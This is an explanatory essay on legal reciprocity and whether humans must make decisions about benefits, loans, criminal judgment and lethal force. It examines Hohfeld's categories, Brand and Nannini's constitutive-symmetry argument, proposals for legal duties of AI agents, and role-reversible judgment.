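# Legal reciprocity and the requirement of a human decision-maker in AI governance

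## Claim-rights, duties and decisions made by machines

Legal reciprocity is the idea that the law binds those who apply it as well as those who are subject to it. The phrase labels a family of views, not a settled doctrine. In AI governance, writers in this family argue that a human must make certain decisions about other people, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and who goes to prison. They mean different things by reciprocity. Some mean shared authority, where both parties to a duty are bound by the same law and would accept the claim if their positions were swapped. Others mean role-reversibility, where whoever judges could one day be judged by the same process. Still others mean answerability, where a decision-maker must give reasons to the person affected and take responsibility for them. A separate proposal would give individuals a new right to a human decision.

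Suppose a statute grants a disability benefit to anyone with a lasting impairment who needs substantial help with daily life. An applicant answers a long list of questions about washing, cooking and getting around, attaches letters from two doctors, and sends the file to the agency. Software scores the file below the threshold, and a week later she receives a refusal in the post.

Her case is invented, but governments have built similar systems. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for one social grant unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the government has appealed. In 2026, Australia amended the law of its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The bill permitted automated administrative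 decision-making within the scheme, as the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) records. Some of the amendments had not yet commenced in October, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013*.

### Hohfeld's scheme

People use the word "right" for several different legal relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) sorted into four types. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rights*.

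| Relation | Definition | What the other party has | In the benefit case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it | A duty | The applicant has a claim to a lawful assessment, and the agency has a duty to give her one |
| Liberty (or privilege) | A has a liberty to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it | No claim | The applicant may send in further medical evidence, and the agency has no claim that she hold it back |
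| Power | A has a power if and only if A can alter her own or someone else's position within this scheme | A liability | The official can grant or refuse the benefit, and the applicant's legal position changes accordingly |
| Immunity | B has an immunity against A when A has no power to change B's position | A disability (Hohfeld's word for the lack of a power) | A clerk without delegated authority cannot refuse her |

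The applicant has a claim to a lawful assessment, though not necessarily a favourable one. If she meets the criteria, she also has a claim to the money. An agency that loses her doctors' letters and then refuses her has wronged her, even if the complete file would have led to the same refusal.

Most disputes about automation concern the official's power. When the official grants the benefit, the applicant gains a claim to regular payments and the agency gains a duty to make them. When the official refuses, the agency's duty to consider the application ends, and the applicant usually gains the power to appeal, which puts a reviewer under a duty to look again. A score has no such legal effect unless a rule gives it one.

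As of 2024, 46 Australian provisions let "a computer" make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Australian Senate from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Where no such provision exists and the statute lets only an authorised officer refuse an application, the applicant has an immunity against refusal by software, though she might have to go to court to establish it.

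The NDIS bill, as the government introduced it, also shows how a power to correct automated decisions can be hard to use. One clause let the chief executive of the scheme's agency replace a computer's decision with a better one, but did not let the chief executive delegate that power. As Brennan and colleagues read it, staff who noticed a mistake could not have corrected it on their own authority. The bill also did not oblige the chief executive to consider every request, so a participant would have had no claim to have hers considered.

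The software itself has no legal duty to the applicant. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI systems currently have no legal status, and proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. For now, the agency has the duty to assess her lawfully, whatever tool it uses.

That duty is a directed duty, meaning that the agency owes it to her in particular and wrongs her by failing in it. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, treat a claim-right and a directed duty as the same relation, described from each party's position. For example, an accused person's right to a fair trial is the judge's duty to see that the trial follows the correct procedure. Some duties are not directed. If an agency had a duty to publish a list of the software it runs and forgot to, it would break the law without wronging this applicant more than anyone else.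 Brand and Nannini set such duties aside and base their argument from reciprocity on directed ones.

### Legal, moral and positive rights

The applicant's claim to a lawful assessment is a legal claim because it derives from her country's law. A moral claim rests on moral reasons and needs no statute. If the legislature abolished the benefit, she would lose her legal claim, but many people would still think that her society owed her support. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction within human rights, describing them both as a set of moral claims and as a legal regime that aims to make those claims a reality.

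The difference between moral and legal duties limits what an argument from reciprocity can show. Brand and Nannini argue about moral duties, so someone still has to show why the agency should have a matching legal duty. A rule that required a human decision-maker wherever anyone had a moral claim would also be too broad, because people have moral claims on shops, employers and neighbours as well as benefits offices.

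"Positive right" is also ambiguous. Philosophers use it for a right to receive a good or service, as opposed to a negative right, which is a right against interference. Welfare assistance is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example. Lawyers call law positive when some authority has laid it down, and a right can be positive in that sense without entitling anyone to a service. The disability benefit is positive in both senses. A right to a human decision is positive in the philosophers' sense because someone has to provide a trained official's time. Whether it is positive in the lawyers' sense depends on the country.

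Such a right can require an agency to provide a human decision-maker, even when its wording suggests only a right to be left alone. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) includes a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The applicant still wants the agency to decide her case, and it can do so while respecting this right only by giving the file to a person.

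### Processing, advising and deciding

Software that only processes a form might check that the applicant answered every question, match her name to her records and send the file to the right office, none of which changes her legal position. Software advises when it produces a score or a recommendation and an official with the power to grant or refuse the application decides what to make of it. It decides when its output changes her legal position without meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the information, time, authority and willingness to reach a different result. Such a decision is solely automated even if a person signs the letter.

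Whether a benefit decision needs a human depends mainly on the criteria the law sets, and little on how sophisticated the software is. Brennan and colleagues imagine a benefit for everyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen. Looking up the name settles eligibility, and a clerk doing it by hand would add nothing. If the law also requires that the citizen would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely that is. Brennan and colleagues think such judgments are generally unsuitable for automation, because software fits people into categories or past patterns and handles unusual circumstances badly. That is a prediction about performance, and better software could weaken it. The disability benefit also requires judgment, because "substantial help with daily life" is not a fact that anyone can look up.

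Official descriptions do not always make clear which kind of task a government plans to automate. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the bill as allowing computers to do "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", with a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Brennan and colleagues, writing in May about the bill as introduced, found a clause that expressly let programs exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments, and they knew of no precedent for it in Australian law. "Processing claims" can evidently include refusing a claim as well as checking a date.

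Advising and deciding are harder to tell apart, because a person is present in both. Under a model announced for the NDIS in 2025, staff would interview each participant using an assessment tool, I-CAN version 6, which would generate a support plan and its funding. Staff could previously amend the plan, but under the new model they could only request another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the scheme's agency said that this was not an automated system, since trained and accredited assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a human reduces automation only by having real power over the outcome. On Hohfeld's scheme they are right, because the interviewer supplies information but has no power to settle the plan. They report that assessors for Australian aged care already have to accept the results of a similar tool, introduced in July 2024.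 It had drawn 834 requests for review by March 2026, though that figure is hard to interpret without the total number of assessments.

Authority to overrule the software is not enough either. Brand and Nannini describe a bank employee who approves an opaque system's recommendation on a loan without knowing the reasons for it. The only reason the employee could give the customer is that the AI recommended it, and in their view the employee then acts as an instrument of the system. The benefits official who signs whatever the score suggests is in the same position, despite having full legal power to decide otherwise.

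Some designers instead let the outcome determine whether a human must decide. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone. Brennan and colleagues would similarly tolerate automated discretion where it clearly benefits the person, and they observe that every example of automation in the government's explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. Under the *AllotNet* rule, the software could not refuse the disability applicant, but it could still put her at the back of the queue, which may be little different from a refusal if she needs help now.

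### What a responsible AI framework is

A responsible AI framework is an organised set of commitments about how a government, company or other body will build, buy and use AI. Documents with that name differ greatly in whom they bind.

Principles such as fairness and transparency are not legally binding. An agency that ignores the principles it has published breaks its word and may also breach a moral duty. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that human rights place responsibilities on companies and individuals as well as on states. Standards bind organisations that adopt them or accept them by contract. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is voluntary.

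Internal policies and executive directives bind officials through the chain of command, and the executive can withdraw them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states govern AI, gives a federal example. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out.

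Statutes bind whomever the legislature names, and they are harder to undo. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires effective human oversight of them. The disability agency's software would count as high-risk, although an amendment has deferred the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. A statute may still leave the applicant relying on someone else to enforce it. Colorado's 2026 law provides for notice, correction and human review, but Gaikwad and colleagues note that the state's attorney general enforces it and individuals cannot sue.

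### Two proposals

A human decision-maker requirement obliges institutions to have a human make certain decisions, whether or not the affected person asks. A right to a human decision entitles an individual to have a human make or review a decision about them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) called the right novel and observed that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines entirely from some kinds of decision.

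In Hohfeld's terms, a right to contest or opt out combines a power with a claim. An applicant who asks places the agency under a new duty. The requirement of a human decision-maker is a duty from the start, whether or not anyone asks.

An institution can have a duty that the affected individual cannot enforce. A North Carolina policy directs state agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but disclaims any enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues found no state AI instrument in effect that would entitle a benefits claimant to learn that an agency had used AI, to challenge its role, or to have an AI-related error corrected. The claimant has only the general appeal available in public assistance cases. The state's AI plan also recommends that a person make the final determination. If North Carolina adopted that recommendation with the same disclaimer, agencies would be required to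 have a person decide, but the claimant could not enforce that requirement.

Philosophers would disagree about whether she had a right in that situation. Will theorists hold that rights exist to give their holders control over what others owe them, and she would have no control over this duty. Interest theorists hold that rights protect their holders' interests, so they could say that the agency owed her a human decision even though she could not enforce it. Either way, someone other than the claimant would have to notice the breach and act on it.

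A right to contest an automated decision can also exist without a requirement that a human make the decision. Suppose an agency's software refuses a thousand applicants, the agency offers each of them a human review, and thirty accept. The agency has respected everyone's right to contest the decision, though no human has looked at the other 970 files. This arrangement would violate a requirement that a human make every refusal. Such a requirement would also bind an applicant who would rather have an answer from the software today than from an official in four months, whereas she could choose not to use a right to opt out.

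*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it is still debated whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to object to automated decisions or prohibits such decisions in general. If it gives a right to object, an applicant who does not object has no complaint under it. But if it is a prohibition, an agency breaks the law when its software refuses her application, even if she does not object, unless an exception applies.

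## The argument that only humans can stand on both sides of a duty

Whether lawyers read Article 22 as a right or as a prohibition, they still need a reason why anyone should owe an applicant a human decision. The philosopher Joshua Brand argues that a duty holds only between parties who could each owe it to the other. On his account, a machine could never be in that position, so it should not decide what one person owes another. If Brand is right, even a system that never made a mistake would be unfit to refuse the disability benefit.

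Brand has made the argument about weapons and, with Luca Nannini, about explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing people why a system produced its output. In numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. If a person has a claim-right, someone else has a duty to that person.
2. A duty binds only if the party who owes it and the party who can claim it stand under the same authority.
3. They stand under the same authority only if each can conceive of being in the other's position.
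4. Each can conceive of this only if the two are alike in certain basic ways. Brand's term for the likeness is constitutive symmetry.
5. Machines are not like humans in those ways and never will be.
6. Whoever decides a person's claim stands in the place of the party who owes the duty.
7. So a human must decide.

The first step only restates Hohfeld's definition of a claim. Brand and Nannini argue openly for the next four. Much of the difficulty lies in the sixth, which they discuss far less. It appears when they describe AI as filling an authoritative role and replacing a fully rational human, such as a bank employee or a legal professional.

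### Shared authority and the bank loan

The idea of shared authority comes from Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian philosopher. In her view, if a duty is objectively true, it has authority over everyone involved, including anyone who might later be on either side of it. Brand and Nannini contrast this with the view of David Hume, whom they read as treating moral duties as social contracts that rest on power.

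Her example is French law. I can invoke French law to oblige you to do something only if it applies to you, and by invoking it I accept that it applies to me too. Brand and Nannini say that the other person must be French, which is too narrow, since a German tourist driving through Lyon also has to keep to the speed limit. But the main point still holds. Someone who said "French law forbids you to do that, though it doesn't apply to me" would be giving an order, and mentioning French law would add nothing to it.

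Brand and Nannini apply this to a loan. The owner of a small business asks a bank for money and demands that it judge her application on merit, without discrimination. To show that this is more than a preference, she has to concede that if the bank employee she is dealing with left, started a business and asked her for a loan, the employee could demand the same of her. Otherwise she would only be asking for special treatment. By conceding this, she accepts a rule that applies to both of them, whichever of them is asking for the loan.

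If a credit-scoring model replaces the employee, it can apply the bank's criteria, perhaps more evenly than the employee did. But it will never need a loan, and it has no business to lose if the bank treats it unfairly. Brand and Nannini conclude that the model cannot change places with the owner as another human could, so the two share no authority and the model cannot owe her a fair review. They write that humans and AI "cannot co-exist in the same moral setting".

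They also cite Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint*, without going into it. In one of Darwall's examples, someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is a bad thing that this person is well placed to stop, or you could demand that they get off because it is your foot. The demand gives them a different kind of reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand and on their ability to recognise that authority and hold themselves to what you demand. A robot built to step off any foot its sensor detected would relieve the pain without responding to a demand.

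Brand and Nannini require the two parties to actively recognise each other and share reasons, which is Darwall's condition and concerns what a party can do. They also require constitutive symmetry, meaning that the parties must have the same basic constitution, regardless of what they can do. Two parties could meet one requirement without meeting the other, and constitutive symmetry is much harder to defend.

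### Claimants who cannot change places

A newborn has claims on her parents but cannot concede any to them in return. Many people think that animals have claims too, at least against cruelty. In a footnote, Brand and Nannini agree with Korsgaard that making duties reciprocally does not work for children and animals, but they reply that AI always takes the place of a rational adult who holds authority over someone, never that of a child or an animal.

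That distinction is fair, because a person who decides needs abilities that a person with a claim may lack. But it means that step 2 is no longer true in general. If the newborn has claims, then a duty can bind even where only one party can imagine the other's position. Korsgaard would hardly object, since the book from which Brand and Nannini take the French example is subtitled *Our Obligations to the Other Animals*.

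These cases are not marginal in a disability benefits office. Some applicants have advanced dementia, or an intellectual disability so severe that they cannot imagine being the official. The agency still owes them a lawful assessment. Any theory that made their claims depend on an ability to reverse roles would exclude some of the people the benefit exists to help.

Brand and Nannini could instead adopt a narrower principle, that whoever exercises authority over a person must be able to conceive of being subject to it, whether or not that person could ever exercise it. This would still exclude machines if they lack that ability. It also resembles a separate argument in democratic theory, that judges should be liable to judgment by the same process. But it would need a new defence, because Korsgaard's reasoning is about two parties who make law for each other, and under this principle only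 one of them makes law for the other.

### What the parties must have in common

Brand and Nannini describe constitutive symmetry in several ways. In one description, the shared quality is being human, which settles the question by definition. This also fits badly with their statement that a moral law commits "any rational being", whatever its role. If a visitor from another planet could understand and keep promises, most people would probably say it could owe somebody a duty.

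Brand and Nannini also cite the philosopher Peter Asaro for the claim that machines do not justify their actions by moral norms the way humans do. This is relevant to owing a duty, but it describes an ability that machines might acquire, and Brand and Nannini want a conclusion that holds regardless of technical progress.

So the argument has to depend mostly on vulnerability. Machines do not worry about dying or feel insecure, and Brand and Nannini think such worries shape how people reason about what to do. Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, considers mortality the most important difference.

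A loan officer may not need to be mortal. The exchange of roles happens in thought, and people regularly imagine positions they could never occupy. A man who decides claims for maternity benefit will never be pregnant, yet he can owe the claimant a fair decision and can work out what a refusal would mean for her. If he needs only an accurate grasp of what she stands to lose, a machine might have that too. If he needs stakes of some kind in his own life, today's machines probably lack them. Even then, the stakes would not have to include death, because a loan officer who sincerely believed he would live for ever could still treat applicants fairly.

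Brand could answer that nobody really understands a loss without having something to lose, and that a machine only handles descriptions of losses. Susienka (2026) similarly argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that AI does not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion, and that without it AI can neither make a genuine moral judgment nor authentically communicate respect. This is plausible for compassion but less so for duty, because people can fulfil many duties without sympathy. A tax inspector who has never felt sympathy for a taxpayer still has a duty to assess the return correctly, and is able to do so.

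Brand's argument makes no prediction about what machines will be able to do, so no demonstration of their abilities can refute it. He considers this an advantage, and it is one against opponents who promise that the next system will be fairer. But it also means that he cannot cite the failures of actual systems as support. His argument depends on whether the difference he identifies between humans and machines matters to duties, and he has not shown that mortality does.

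### Companies, states and their instruments

The bank is not mortal either. It may outlive everyone who works there, and if its borrower is also a company, neither party to the loan can die or feel insecure. A state can never apply for the disability benefit it provides. Yet companies and states regularly owe duties, and they make most of the decisions that people want a human to make.

Brand and Nannini allow for this by letting a "collective of individuals" stand on either side of a duty, with its members holding the duty or the right through their social position. The bank's duty would then rest on the people who run it, all of whom might one day need a loan. But the same people run a bank that lends by software. Its directors chose the model and its staff set the threshold. If their being human gives the bank the required likeness to a borrower when an employee reviews the application,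 it should also do so when a model reviews it.

Brand and Nannini therefore have trouble saying who owes the duty once software makes the decision. If the software owes it, then by their own reasoning there is no duty, because software cannot owe anything. The business owner would lose her claim merely because the bank changed its procedures, which nobody should accept. If the bank still owes the duty, then the parties are the owner and the bank, and the software is an instrument that doesn't need to resemble either of them any more than a calculator does.

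Courts and tribunals have generally kept the duty with the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for wrong information the chatbot gave a customer about a refund. According to the title of a short 2025 article by Brand, as listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the chatbot "illustrates persistent agency and responsibility gap problems for AI". At least for the customer, the tribunal closed that gap by holding the airline responsible.

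A cash machine raises the same difficulty. An account holder has a claim to her money. The machine checks her balance and pays her or declines, with no human involved, and few people would say the bank wrongs her by not sending the request to a cashier. So something can settle a claim without being capable of owing a duty. Brand and Nannini could reply that a cash machine applies a rule people have already fixed, whereas a lending model makes a judgment for which a person would need reasons. That is sensible, but it limits the requirement to decisions that involve judgment.

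The argument lacks a premise about delegation. Some duties require a person to act personally. A judge may use a calculator to add up the damages, but she may not send her brother to hear the witnesses, however wise he is. If the business owner's claim is that somebody at the bank should weigh the reasons for and against her application, then the bank fails her when nobody does, even if the model reaches the right answer. Brand and Nannini could draw this premise from their requirement that the parties share reasons. But they would then hardly need constitutive symmetry, because they would only have to show that the bank owes her this consideration and that software cannot provide it.

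Susienka argues for roughly this conclusion without a symmetry condition. Her cases involve people whose role gives them duties to a particular person, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. She takes the notion of recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply as human moral agents, from an earlier work of Darwall's (1977). She thinks that in a high-stakes decision such respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgment for this person while aware of what it will do to their life. On her view, a judge who reads out a sentence that a system produced has not done that, and the defendant has lost something even if every human expert would have chosen the same sentence.

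Susienka considers the objection that AI systems are now agents themselves. She replies that they have goals and respond to their surroundings but cannot take moral responsibility. She adds that even if they could, they would lack the relationship to the person that makes the duty belong to a particular doctor or judge. The second reply is better because it does not depend on what machines can do. It applies to humans too, since even a brilliant surgeon from another hospital cannot simply take over a doctor's responsibility for a patient.

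She therefore claims only a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the boundaries to public deliberation. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years fits her account well. A business owner who has never dealt with the bank before fits it less well, and a disability applicant falls somewhere between them, depending on how much citizens owe one another through their institutions.

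### Legal duties for AI agents

All this concerns moral duties. A legislature has more freedom, and could decide that an AI agent owes legal duties even though it holds no claims. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) gives a reason to do so. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions for their principals, the people or organisations they represent. But AI agents currently have no legal status, so they have no legal duties to follow.

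One solution is a legal fiction in which an AI agent counts as violating the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, if it does something that would have violated the Act had a human done it. O'Keefe thinks that the fiction will become hard to apply. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a court would struggle to decide whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. The fiction also fails for any statute written only for AI agents, since no human could violate it. He therefore prefers, in some cases, to give AI agents actual legal duties.

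His further reason concerns liability. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that an employee commits at work. Some scholars want to extend this doctrine to AI agents and their principals. But it applies only if the employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one unless it has a duty to breach.

If a legislature adopted O'Keefe's proposal, the law would contain parties that could stand on only one side of a duty. Shared authority would then be at most an ideal for legal duties, and a legislature could depart from it by statute. Brand might reply that these would be duties in name only, a technique for controlling machines and the people behind them. That reply has some force, since O'Keefe mainly wants courts to be able to classify an agent's actions as lawful or unlawful. An applicant might welcome a software agent's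 legal duty to assess her correctly, because she could sue someone when it failed, but the duty would not mean that anyone had considered her case.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects artificial legal persons outright. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), Bryson argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, so giving one legal personhood would break both justice and democracy. The reasoning is about power, although it sounds like constitutive symmetry. If the law gave responsibility to something that a company can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become a means of extending the power of capital. Large foundation models are harder to copy, but Bryson considers them corporate infrastructure, and corporations are not people either. Giving some humans too much power does the same damage.

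The ability to be copied distinguishes machines from people more convincingly than mortality does. A bank can run ten thousand copies of a model, but it cannot produce ten thousand new loan officers overnight. Copying is clearly relevant to who should hold authority, whereas the fear of death is relevant only under a particular theory of moral reasoning. Unlike Brand's argument, however, Bryson's is mainly about giving artefacts legal standing. It does not rule out a bank using a model if the bank takes full responsibility for the result and claims no legal standing for the model.

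Bryson and O'Keefe disagree less than their conclusions suggest. O'Keefe treats legal personhood as a bundle of duties and rights, and takes no position on whether AI agents should have it. He says that imposing duties creates no obligation to add rights later, but admits it would make adding them easier, which Bryson would presumably count against the proposal. Bryson's worry about responsibility also applies to duties without rights if a company could use them to shift blame to its software, but it applies much less if the principal has to pay. A statute that made the benefits agency's software solely responsible for unlawful refusals would leave the applicant with a claim against something that owns nothing. If the statute instead made the agency liable for the software's breaches too, she would be better protected than either Bryson or O'Keefe might have expected. Passing either version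 would not show that software ought to make these decisions.

### Autonomous weapons

Brand first developed the argument about weapons that find, select and attack targets without meaningful human oversight. He starts from *jus in bello*, the part of the law of war that governs how armies fight. Its principles of discrimination and proportionality require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to limit the harm attacks do to civilians. He argues that these principles are deontological, meaning that whether conduct is right or wrong depends on duties and not only on results. In his view, they derive from Kant's duty to treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means.

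Asaro and the philosopher Robert Sparrow had already objected that a machine cannot recognise the humanity of the person it is about to kill, because it detects only a pattern of data in the shape of a human being. Brand agrees but thinks this supports only a temporary ban, because a future machine might do better. He notes that the roboticist Ronald Arkin uses that possibility to defend such weapons. Brand also complains that Asaro and Sparrow consider only one side of the relationship, how the weapon regards its target.

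He argues that when a civilian in a war zone demands that soldiers not target her, she must concede that if their roles were reversed, a soldier who had become a civilian could demand the same of her. No such exchange is possible with a machine, because it has no mortal life to lose. He concludes that a machine can never have the same duty as she does, so the ban must be permanent.

The argument is stronger here than it is for loans, because mortality is at least relevant to killing. A soldier who knows what it is to fear death may hesitate where a machine would not. But the difficulty about instruments also applies, since the commander who sends the weapon out is a mortal human who could become a civilian. Brand has to show that the weapon replaces the commander in the relationship with the target and is more than a complicated way of firing at her.

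Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves make a version of this objection. They argue that if respect for the target rules out autonomous weapons, it also rules out cruise missiles and long-range artillery, whose operators never see the people they kill, and that a war restricted to close combat would be much deadlier. According to a Canadian-led UN study that Brand cites in reply, small-scale fighting and better medical care have done more than long-range artillery to make wars less deadly. He adds that states can ban autonomous weapons even if other weapons also breach the moral law. His reply answers the prediction about casualties but not the comparison between autonomous weapons and other long-range weapons. He could have said that a human chooses the missile's target, but he would then have to explain why a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area has not chosen in the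 relevant sense.

The most serious challenge is that such machines might save lives. Brand considers a ten per cent reduction in casualties and acknowledges how hard it would be to put philosophical principle ahead of that. He answers that military strategy, not rogue soldiers, causes most unlawful deaths. Armies can therefore reduce casualties substantially by changing strategy, and there is evidence that they have, so deaths could fall even if the machines were banned.

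An army could change its strategy and also use the machines, and this might save more people than doing either alone. To hold his position, Brand would then have to say that the ban is right even though people die because of it. He comes close to admitting this when he says that the objection deserves further discussion, and that he sympathises with those who support the weapons for their results, since each soldier a machine replaces is a human life out of danger.

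Other writers dispute Brand's starting point. *Deontology, consequentialism and reciprocity in contemporary just war thinking* describes a long tension between soldiers and both philosophers and lawyers. The philosophers and lawyers reason about war from duties, while soldiers tend to reason from consequences and put great weight on reciprocity. By reciprocity, soldiers presumably mean the expectation that if one side shows restraint, the other will too. Brand's idea does not include this expectation, since his civilian keeps her claim however badly her own side behaves. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, challenges the prominent arguments against autonomous weapons by assuming that each is true and using a thought experiment about ideal warfare to derive a contradiction from it.

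*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden of proof on defenders of the weapons when the issue is whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war, and on those who want a ban when they rely on any other reason. Brand presents his ban as something the law of war already implies, which would put the burden on his opponents. But an autonomous weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly and still fail his test of role reversal. That test comes from Korsgaard's philosophy, not from the rules about targeting, so the burden falls more naturally on him.

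### When a human may take advice from AI

Brand and Nannini would let a human use AI's advice in decisions about people, on condition that the human understands the reasons for it. This condition follows from their view of agency, which draws on Korsgaard and Harry Frankfurt. A person acts as an agent when she knows the reasons for an action and adopts them as her own. For example, someone gives money to a friend because the friend is in need and because the giver thinks friends should help each other. A bank employee grants a loan because the applicant's income is high enough for his debts and because the employee's principle is to lend to people who can repay.

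The employee who merely approves an opaque recommendation has no such reasons to share with the applicant, but an explanation can supply them. If the software shows that the applicant's debts drove the score down, the employee can judge whether that is a good reason to refuse him, and adopt or reject it. Brand makes the same point in terms of control in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI*. Explanations allow people to justify what they do and so take responsibility for it, which makes their control over the system meaningful.

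Brand and Nannini acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the available techniques can do this. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, engineers use methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate after the fact how much each feature of an application contributed to the result. These estimates may misrepresent what the model did. Brand and Nannini also report studies in which explanations did not necessarily improve people's understanding of a system or their ability to use it.

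Their condition conflates two things an employee might understand, the reasons for the model's output and the reasons for her own decision. Suppose an opaque model flags a loan application, and she reads the file, finds that the debts are far too high and refuses the loan on that ground. She can tell the applicant exactly why. She doesn't know what the model computed, but it is hard to see why reciprocity would require her to. On this reading, a human could use even a wholly opaque system as a prompt to look harder, so long as the decision rests on grounds she has examined herself. She would need enough time to examine them, which an agency that bought the software to save time may not give her.

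Brand and Nannini are also too quick to call an employee's reliance on the AI's recommendation superficial. Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, because they know how often the tests are right, and patients do not usually feel wronged. An applicant for disability benefit may be entitled to more explanation than a patient, who mostly wants a correct diagnosis. The applicant has a claim under particular criteria, and she cannot work out which of them she failed to meet from knowing that the software is right 95 per cent of the time.

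### Brand's exchange with Sass

In 2025 Brand extended the argument in two papers, both listed on PhilPeople. *Put Yourself in My Shoes* is about algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advice or decisions even when people know an algorithm performs better. Researchers usually treat this as a bias that makes decisions slower and less accurate. Brand thinks they have missed a moral disagreement. He says that supporters of algorithmic decisions and those who distrust them speak different moral languages, and he uses reciprocity and vulnerability to reconsider what value the distrust might have. A preference for human decisions is weak evidence that anyone owes people such decisions, but Brand is right that the preference can't be shown to be a mistake on grounds of accuracy alone.

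The other paper, *The Transcendental Argument for Shared Humanity*, replies to a critic named Sass. A transcendental argument tries to show that something we already accept would be impossible without something else. Here Brand defends the broadest form of his conclusion, which covers human decision-making wherever one party has a duty and another has the matching right. No title on the list applies this conclusion to legislation or to a responsible AI framework, so the step from a moral duty to a legal requirement is missing.

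According to Brand's summary, Sass raises two objections. One is that algorithms may produce better results even by humane standards such as fairness and compassion, which is part of the wider case for letting the more accurate decision-maker decide. If shared humanity were a precondition of duties, good results could not replace it, so this objection and Brand's argument largely address different questions.

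The other objection is harder for Brand to answer. Sass suggests that institutions could honour the human concerns behind Brand's view through the way they communicate, without giving a human discretion over the decision. The disability agency might let software decide and have a trained official telephone the applicant, explain the reasons and listen to her. On Brand and Nannini's account, this is not enough because the official has no power to reject the reasons she passes on. But if the applicant mentions a doctor's letter that the software misread, and the official can send the case back, then the official has some of the power that Brand wants a human to have. Brand and Sass have less to disagree about the more often she can use it.

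## The argument that a judge should be able to change places with the judged

For Brand, the parties to a duty exchange positions only in thought. The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson want something closer to a real exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions about others should themselves be exposed to the effects of such decisions. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal trial.

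They begin by setting aside the usual defence of human judges, that people notice errors machines miss. They find that defence plausible today but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. They want a reason that would still hold if a machine were more accurate than every human judge.

They find that reason in equality. Citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for what their courts do, and any of them could have been today's judge. A judge should therefore be able to say that the decision applies limits "we" have set for ourselves, and that somebody else happens to be subject to it this time. The defendant should be able to say that "we" run this process, and that somebody else happens to be running it today. When both statements are true, a conviction is an act of self-government, even from the point of view of the person who goes to prison. A machine could print the judge's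 statement, but however accurate its decisions were, the statement would be false, because the machine is not one of the citizens who set the limits and will never have to live within them.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has value in itself, even if it makes decisions no more accurate. That leaves open how much accuracy a country should give up for it. Suppose that human courts wrongly convicted fifty people in every ten thousand and machine courts only five. Keeping human judges would then mean wrongly imprisoning forty-five more people in every ten thousand, and someone would have to explain to them why democratic equality justified it.

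### The jury and the robot defendant

Jurors are private citizens who hear a case and go home, and any of them could later be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument rests on jurors responding to the task of judging as humans and not as officials. It does not depend on jurors knowing right from wrong better than officials do, though they think this may be true. Even where a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict, they think a jury makes the legal system recognise the human toll of judgment and turns the trial into a democratic act. They claim that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, but not that it is why juries arose.

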